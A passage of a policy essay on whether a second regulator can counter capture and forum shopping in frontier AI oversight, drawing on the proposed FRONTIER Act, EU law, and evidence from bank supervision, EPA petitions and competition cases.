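### What would make the threat believable

**Independent information** matters most, because the other conditions are of little use without it. It explains much of why Norway succeeded against Meta and Hamburg failed against Facebook. If a second enforcer learns about a case only from the first-line regulator's file, the first-line regulator decides when it learns. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would send their reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same moment, so the developer could not soften them first. This would not help if the department itself failed to act, and the states' copies of the regular assessments would be redacted.

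An automatic deadline helps only if missing it triggers action. Under the DSA, a missed deadline leads only to a letter from the European Commission. The AI Act's safeguard procedure is much better because a national ban extends to other member states unless one of them objects in time. Congress could adopt a similar rule, under which a narrow, temporary restriction would take effect unless the Secretary rejected the auditor's referral within a week.

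Even a weaker duty, to give reasons for a refusal, would probably make officials read referrals more carefully, because whoever signs the refusal takes responsibility for what happens next. It would also give American courts a duty they could enforce, since answering a referral is the kind of specific action that the *Norton* ruling lets them compel. A court could order the Secretary to answer within days, but not to halt the model.

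Carrying out a threat of escalation takes staff. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, posted on the forum LessWrong, a single line in the bill's definitions creates the office that would run the system. The bill authorises no budget or special hiring powers and allows only limited fees. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years for an existing federal AI centre, with permission to pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The new office would have 180 days to write the rules for safety plans and auditors, before it had assessed any models. If an emergency referral arrived in the office's second year, the Secretary might have nobody able to judge whether the auditor was right. A Secretary who is unsure may do nothing, and a deadline would not resolve the uncertainty.

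### False alarms

Anything that makes escalation easier will also make mistaken escalation easier. Suppose auditors carry out 100 assessments, and in one of them the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. They have a 90 percent chance of recognising it, and they wrongly see such a risk in 5 percent of the other 99. On average, they would make about six referrals, of which 0.9, or roughly 15 percent, would be correct.

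If a referral means a 15 percent chance of an event that kills or injures more than 50 people, a law that turned each referral into a 90-day ban would usually ban a model that was not about to cause such an event. Customers would lose a service they relied on, and officials might come to distrust auditors. But a 15 percent chance is still far too high to ignore. Requiring a written answer within days is clearly justified, because a false alarm would then take only a few days of expert work. Whether an automatic restriction is justified depends on how narrow it is and how often auditors are right, and nobody will know how often they are right until some have been working for a few years.

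Officials can raise false alarms as well. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, examines how federal agencies used an emergency declared by the President to shorten environmental reviews for extractive energy projects and override the planned retirement of coal and gas power plants. It finds that these measures departed from past practice and rested on "shaky legal ground". A commerce secretary with the power to halt AI models could likewise claim an emergency at a company that had displeased the administration.

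The FRONTIER Act deals with this risk fairly well. Orders expire, the Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing, and a court can review any final order. The weakest point is the provisional order, which no court could review for up to 45 days except on constitutional grounds. That is a long time for a company to be without its main product. But these protections apply only when the Secretary acts. A Secretary who tried to favour one developer by restricting its rival would face a hearing, but could ignore an auditor's warning about the favoured developer without facing any challenge.

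## Whether a second enforcer counters capture and forum shopping

A good trigger can bring the Dublin chatbot's case to a second enforcer on a fixed date, but that enforcer may be no better than the first. The claim that second enforcers counter capture and forum shopping needs five premises:

1. The interests that captured the first-line regulator have not captured the second enforcer too.
2. The second enforcer learns of the failure.
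3. It has the power and the skill to act.
4. It acts before most of the harm occurs.
5. Companies expect it to act and cannot escape it.

If each of the five premises held in four cases out of five, independently of the others, all five would hold in about a third of cases. A premise can also hold in part, since an enforcer that acts too late to help one victim may still deter other companies.

AI regulators have too short a record to test whether a second enforcer counters capture and forum shopping. Bank supervisors, environmental agencies and competition authorities have worked alongside second enforcers for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

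### Would the second enforcer be more independent?

American banks provide the best evidence that a second enforcer can be tougher than the first. A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most of these banks every 12 or 18 months, as long as the bank is healthy and not too large.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) uses this rotation to avoid a problem in most comparisons of regulators. A weak bank may choose a lenient supervisor, so an apparent difference between supervisors may be a difference between their banks. Under the rotation, state and federal examiners take turns examining the same bank, on a schedule the bank did not choose.

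Examiners rate each bank from 1 (soundest) to 5 (weakest). In the 2013 version of the study, which covers 1996 to 2010, Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading banks more often. While federal examiners were in charge, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits.

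A similar comparison became possible in Europe in November 2014, when the European Central Bank (ECB) took over the supervision of the euro area's largest banks from national authorities. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) looks at German companies that borrowed both from a bank that moved to ECB supervision and from one that stayed under national supervision. It compares the *risk weights* the banks gave to the same borrower. A higher risk weight means the bank must hold more capital against the loan.

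Before the move, large banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower than small banks did for the same company, although the large banks lost more on those loans. After the move, risk weights at the ECB's banks rose by about 7 points relative to the others, and the large banks' advantage disappeared.

The two studies give different reasons why local supervisors were lenient. American state examiners were most lenient when local unemployment was high, and where they had less training and experience. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs at the banks. German supervisors favoured large banks but not troubled ones, which fits capture better than concern for the local economy, but they may instead have trusted large banks' risk models too much.

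Broader studies of ECB supervision found similar results. *Centralised or decentralised banking supervision?* compared 746 European banks from 2011 to 2018 and found that credit risk fell at ECB-supervised banks relative to nationally supervised ones. Baum, Ludolph and Tonzer (2026), in *The Single Supervisory Mechanism, Loan Growth vs. Volatility, and Granular Risk Spillovers*, found lower risk and slower but steadier lending up to 2021. Lending became steadier mainly in countries whose own supervision had been weak. These studies are less convincing than the German one because they compare very large banks with smaller ones during years of other reforms.

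None of this shows that a second enforcer would be independent of a frontier developer. The American banks were small, with average assets in 1996 of $95 million or $160 million, depending on the type of bank. A bank that size may have influence in its state capital but not in Washington, whereas OpenAI or Google can lobby in Dublin, Brussels, Sacramento and Washington at once. Zenner and Koomen report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million in 2021 to €151 million in 2025, and that the five largest American platforms had more than one meeting a day with the Commission. They also suspect that the Commission sometimes holds back before anyone has threatened it.

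The best reply to the objection that a second enforcer could also be captured is that it only needs to be under different influence. The French authority may hear from the same lobbyists as the Irish one, but France does not stand to lose the jobs in Dublin. Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste point out that the European Data Protection Board, on which the French authority sits, has often required stricter measures than Ireland proposed.

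This reply is stronger when the second enforcer is a peer regulator or a state than when it is a central body. The higher level is also not always stricter. In mortgage lending, for example, the federal Comptroller tried to stop New York from investigating the banks. Legislators who allow escalation only to a higher level assume they know in advance which level the industry will influence most.

### Learning of the failure

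Under the American bank rotation, the other examiner comes whether or not anyone reports a failure. The arrangement is therefore closer to concurrent enforcement than to fallback enforcement, which may explain much of the good result.

How often the tougher examiner comes also seems to matter. Before the rotation, federal and state examiners both visited a state-chartered bank in every cycle. Agarwal and colleagues matched these banks with similar ones whose supervision did not change, and compared the two years before the rotation began with the two years after. Once the examiners took turns, the state-chartered banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans. The most likely explanation is that they now faced the tougher examiner half as often.

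American environmental law relies much more on outsiders. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets states run most federal pollution programmes. For example, it has authorised 47 states to issue water pollution permits. Anyone can petition the EPA to take back a state's programme.

Hammond and Markell (2013), in *Administrative Proxies for Judicial Review*, collected 58 such petitions from 1987 to 2011. The total is fewer than three a year for the whole country, even in a field with organised campaigners and visible harm. Local environmental groups took part in 46 of the petitions, and lawyers filed more than 80 percent. The teacher in Lyon has no local group for people whose pictures a chatbot has altered, and a skipped safety test affects no particular local community that could organise a petition.

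Moving a case to a more distant enforcer can also lose information. Haselmann and colleagues found that, for less risky loans, banks under ECB supervision became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. The banks' estimates for different borrowers also moved closer together. The ECB treated banks more equally than the German supervisors had, but apparently knew less about them. It was also stricter where its supervisory teams included fewer people from the bank's home country, so adding local staff to regain that knowledge might bring back some of the leniency.

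This trade-off is probably weaker for frontier AI. A German supervisor knew German companies and could judge whether a loan to them was sound. An Irish regulator has no comparable advantage over one in Brussels, because most of the people who understand the model work for its developer in California, and both regulators know far less than the developer does.

Both enforcers may also consult the same few outside experts, in which case the second is likely to miss what the first one missed. Zenner and Koomen warn that regulators without technical staff depend on outside experts, some of whom have undisclosed ties to the companies. Requiring experts to disclose their clients would be an easy improvement.

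### Power, staff and skill

In environmental law, a weak settlement can block a second enforcer. Harmon Industries, which made railway equipment in Missouri, dumped used solvents on the ground behind its plant for years. Missouri settled with the company without a fine. The EPA thought this too lenient and pursued its own case, in which an administrative judge imposed a penalty of $586,716.

In *Harmon Industries v. Browner* (1999), a federal appeals court held that the state's settlement barred the EPA's case. In the court's view, the EPA could act only if the state did nothing or the EPA withdrew the state's authority to run the programme. Where that ruling applies, a company therefore has good reason to settle early with the more lenient enforcer.

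Another appeals court disagreed three years later. Colorado had ordered Power Engineering, a Denver metal-plating business, to fix many violations of hazardous waste law, but not to set aside money for the clean-up. The federal government asked Colorado to enforce that duty too, and sued the company when Colorado did not. A court ordered the company to guarantee $2.1 million, later reduced to $1.3 million, according to the Department of Justice's 2003 Supreme Court brief, *Power Engineering Co. v. United States*. The appeals court rejected the company's argument, which Harmon had also made, that the state's action ruled out a federal one.

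That victory would be harder to repeat under a new AI law. According to the EPA, the appeals court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the agency's reasonable reading of it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring in this way. If Congress wants to let a second enforcer act after a weak settlement, it should now say so in the statute.

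*Harmon* left the EPA with the option of taking back a state's whole programme, which it hardly ever does. Of the 58 petitions that Hammond and Markell studied, four led to formal proceedings on the EPA's own initiative and none to a withdrawal. The agency would have to run any programme it took back, and it lacks the money. When one state offered to return part of a programme, the EPA "reacted with abject horror", according to a law professor whom Hammond and Markell quote.

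The petitions still seem to have had some effect. The EPA looked into nearly all of them informally, and states agreed to measurable changes on 53 percent of the concerns raised. Hammond and Markell could not check whether the states made those changes or whether the petitions caused them. In Louisiana, the EPA set seven performance measures after a 2001 petition and later declared that the state had met them all. But in 2012 the agency's inspector general found that Louisiana still had the lowest enforcement levels in its region.

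European competition law lets a central body take over a single case instead of a whole programme. Under Article 11(6) of Regulation 1/2003, national competition authorities lose their power over a case once the Commission opens proceedings, as national regulators do under the DSA. The Commission adopted 225 antitrust enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). The Commission must open proceedings before it finds an infringement or accepts binding commitments, so in a formal sense it has used Article 11(6) routinely.

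Most of the 225 decisions are better evidence of the Commission acting first than of it acting as a fallback, so the total is a poor measure of how often it rescues stalled cases. The Commission's guidance allows it to step in when a national authority is "unduly drawing out proceedings". There seems to be no public count of how often it has taken over a live case for that reason, but it is probably very rare.

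The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority has a power more clearly designed for cases where a national supervisor fails to act. From 2028 the authority will directly supervise about 40 large financial firms. If it sees signs of serious, repeated or systematic breaches at a firm outside this group, it can ask the national supervisor to investigate. If the supervisor neither complies nor reports what it plans to do within ten working days, the authority can ask the Commission for permission to take over the firm's supervision for up to three years.

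No such takeover appears to have happened yet. On paper, though, this is a better model for AI than the DSA's referral procedure, because a regulator that ignores a case can lose it. However, the Commission must approve the transfer, which brings back the political pressure that a specialised authority should avoid. A supervisor could also keep the case by sending a plausible plan on the ninth day.

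Because there are few frontier developers, a regulator could take over a single developer's case, whereas the EPA would have to run thousands of permits. But the regulator would need people who can test a frontier model, and a body with the legal power to take over may not have them. Zenner and Koomen put the Commission's staffing shortfall for supervising the Digital Markets Act alone at 76 percent.

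### Acting before the model changes

The EPA took 4.4 years on average to finish with a petition, and 14 years in the two slowest cases. That delay may be tolerable when the problem is a state's permit system, which will still exist when the EPA finishes, but an AI model may no longer be in use by the time an order about it is issued.

Court challenges add to the delay. Google's appeals against the Commission's decision on its shopping service lasted more than seven years, and Zenner and Koomen say that the conduct continued throughout. A late fine of €2.4 billion does little to deter a company that, by their account, earned enough to pay it in about two weeks.

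Temporary orders are the best answer to this objection, and a competition authority has already issued one in an AI case. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Meta's plan to keep rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp, but left Italy out because the Italian competition authority was already working on a case. Later that month the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta that it intended to impose interim measures too.

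The Commission therefore got better results by not taking over everything. If it had included Italy, the Italian authority would have lost its case weeks before issuing its order. The example does not apply perfectly to safety, since the authority could read Meta's terms without testing a model. It applies quite well to the Dublin chatbot, since anyone can repeat that test by uploading a photograph.

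Speed also depends on the first-line regulator not undoing what the second enforcer has done. In the bank study, a one-standard-deviation increase in the past gap between federal and state ratings predicted a 40 percent higher chance that a bank would become a problem bank. Agarwal and colleagues think the lenient ratings delayed corrective action. They controlled for the possibility that examiners disagree more about complicated banks and that such banks fail more often, but they could not assign lenient supervisors to banks at random. In the published abstract, they say only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

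### Expecting the second enforcer, and avoiding it

Some of the changes in banks' accounts began before the tougher federal examiners arrived, which is a sign of deterrence. But Agarwal and colleagues call it "window-dressing", because the banks were also preparing to look good on a known date. A developer could likewise tighten a chatbot's filters for the month of a scheduled test, so a second enforcer should be able to test without notice.

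Banks also avoided stricter supervisors. Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, switched to a different federal regulator in 2007 by changing its legal form, after its existing regulators had begun to question its property valuations and riskier loans. In Europe, the ECB took over the supervision of banks with more than €30 billion in assets. Several banks near that threshold shrank during 2013, before the ECB took over, apparently to stay with their national supervisors.

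Risky business can move to a firm under a different regulator even if the original firm stays where it is. Haselmann and colleagues found that banks supervised by the ECB cut their lending to the riskiest companies, while smaller banks under German supervision increased theirs. Almost all the risky corporate bonds in their data ended up with the smaller banks. Baum and colleagues found that banks outside the ECB's supervision lent more in countries where the ECB supervised a larger share of the market, which they attribute to a more stable system. The German results suggest a less comforting explanation, that these banks picked up loans the ECB's banks no longer wanted.

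A frontier developer has fewer such escapes. It cannot stay below a threshold for computing power or spending and still train the most capable models. Under the AI Act, it also cannot escape by choosing where to put its EU office. But the riskiest uses of its models could move to small companies that build on freely downloadable ones. A strict AI Office might drive digital undressing out of the large chatbots and into dozens of apps that national authorities have to find. That would still be progress, because an obscure app reaches fewer people than a large chatbot.

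### Withholding a product

A company can also escape an enforcer by leaving its market, or by threatening to. In July 2024, a month after pausing its AI training on Europeans' posts at the Irish authority's request, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which could process images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When Meta released the Llama 3.2 models that September, the licence gave people and companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal versions. They could still use Meta's text-only models and products that others had built with the multimodal versions.

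Meta complained about unpredictability, and a second enforcer makes the law less predictable unless it is clear when that enforcer can act. A company that has agreed terms with the Irish authority wants to know whether regulators in Hamburg or Rome can reopen them. Developers can also create political pressure by withholding a product, since voters and local businesses may blame the regulator for its absence.

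A company that withholds a product is not always making a threat, though. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023, after the Irish authority said it had not received enough information about privacy. The delay gave Google time to comply, and when it launched Bard a month later, it gave users more information and more control over their data. If a developer keeps an undressing tool out of France because it expects a fine, the law has had its intended effect.

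A developer's threat to withdraw is most convincing in a small market. It could do without customers in one American state or one small European country for a while, but leaving the EU would mean losing a market of about 450 million people. Regulators are therefore in a stronger position when they act together, which is an argument for measures that spread across the EU once one country has adopted them.

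Withholding a product from a market also protects people there only from harms that depend on local access to it. The teacher is safer if the chatbot is unavailable in France, although someone abroad could still upload her picture. Keeping a model out of France does not protect a hospital there from a cyberattack by that model if the developer releases it in the United States or uses it internally. When a developer leaves Europe, the regulator loses its leverage, but much of this kind of risk remains.

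### Too many enforcers

Critics of second enforcers worry more about several regulators doing too much than about regulators doing nothing. A company that has settled with one authority may face different demands from another, and a company that expects this has less reason to settle. One federal court, writing about the EPA, asked of such a company, "With whom should it negotiate?" (quoted by the law firm Venable, 1999, in a discussion of *Harmon*).

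Amazon faced two enforcers in Europe over related conduct. In 2020 the Commission opened a case about how Amazon treated independent sellers, but left out Italy, where the national authority was already investigating. Amazon went to court to have Italy included and lost. Italy fined it €1.13 billion in 2021, while the Commission accepted commitments in 2022 and imposed no fine. Either outcome may have been reasonable, but it is hard to defend both as the best response to one company's business model.

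Strictness also has drawbacks. After the ECB took over supervision, the banks it supervised cut lending to the same company by about 10 percent more than other banks did. German companies that depended on those banks had lower sales and employed fewer people. Some of the lost loans may have been too risky, but sound borrowers could have suffered as well.

Federal enforcement seems to have rarely duplicated state enforcement in environmental law. In its *Power Engineering* brief, the Department of Justice counted 30 federal cases that followed a completed state action in fiscal years 1992 to 1994, under three major pollution laws combined. In 1996 there were four. States brought tens of thousands of enforcement actions during the decade. The department was trying to persuade the Supreme Court that the problem was too rare to hear, so it had no reason to look for more cases. Even so, the numbers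 are too small to suggest constant federal interference.

Political prosecutions are a more serious worry, because a single willing official can bring one. Suppose that each of 50 state attorneys general had a 2 percent chance of bringing a baseless case against a particular developer in a given year. If they decided independently, the developer would face at least one such case in about 64 percent of years. Having many enforcers is a good protection against inaction for the same reason, so a legislature cannot get the full protection without accepting some risk of baseless cases.

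An enforcer may target a company's critics instead of the company, as a dispute involving X shows. In November 2023 Media Matters, a media watchdog, reported that X had shown advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. The attorney general of Texas opened a consumer protection investigation into Media Matters and demanded its records. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the demand as probable retaliation for the group's reporting. By then the dispute had lasted a year and a half and cost Media Matters a considerable amount of money. A large developer could afford such a fight much more easily than a campaign group or a small rival.

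Giving one regulator a monopoly would not remove this danger, because a politically motivated official may control that regulator, and nobody else could then compensate for the bias. Legislators can instead limit what a second enforcer may do. In the *Power Engineering* case, the federal government asked Colorado to enforce the missing duty, warned that it would otherwise sue, and in the end pursued only that duty. Colorado supported the request in court. An AI law could require the same steps, with a notice period of a few days and an exception for emergencies. The French authority would then have to name what the Irish one had left undone, and a company that had already fixed the problem could say so before anyone opened a second case.
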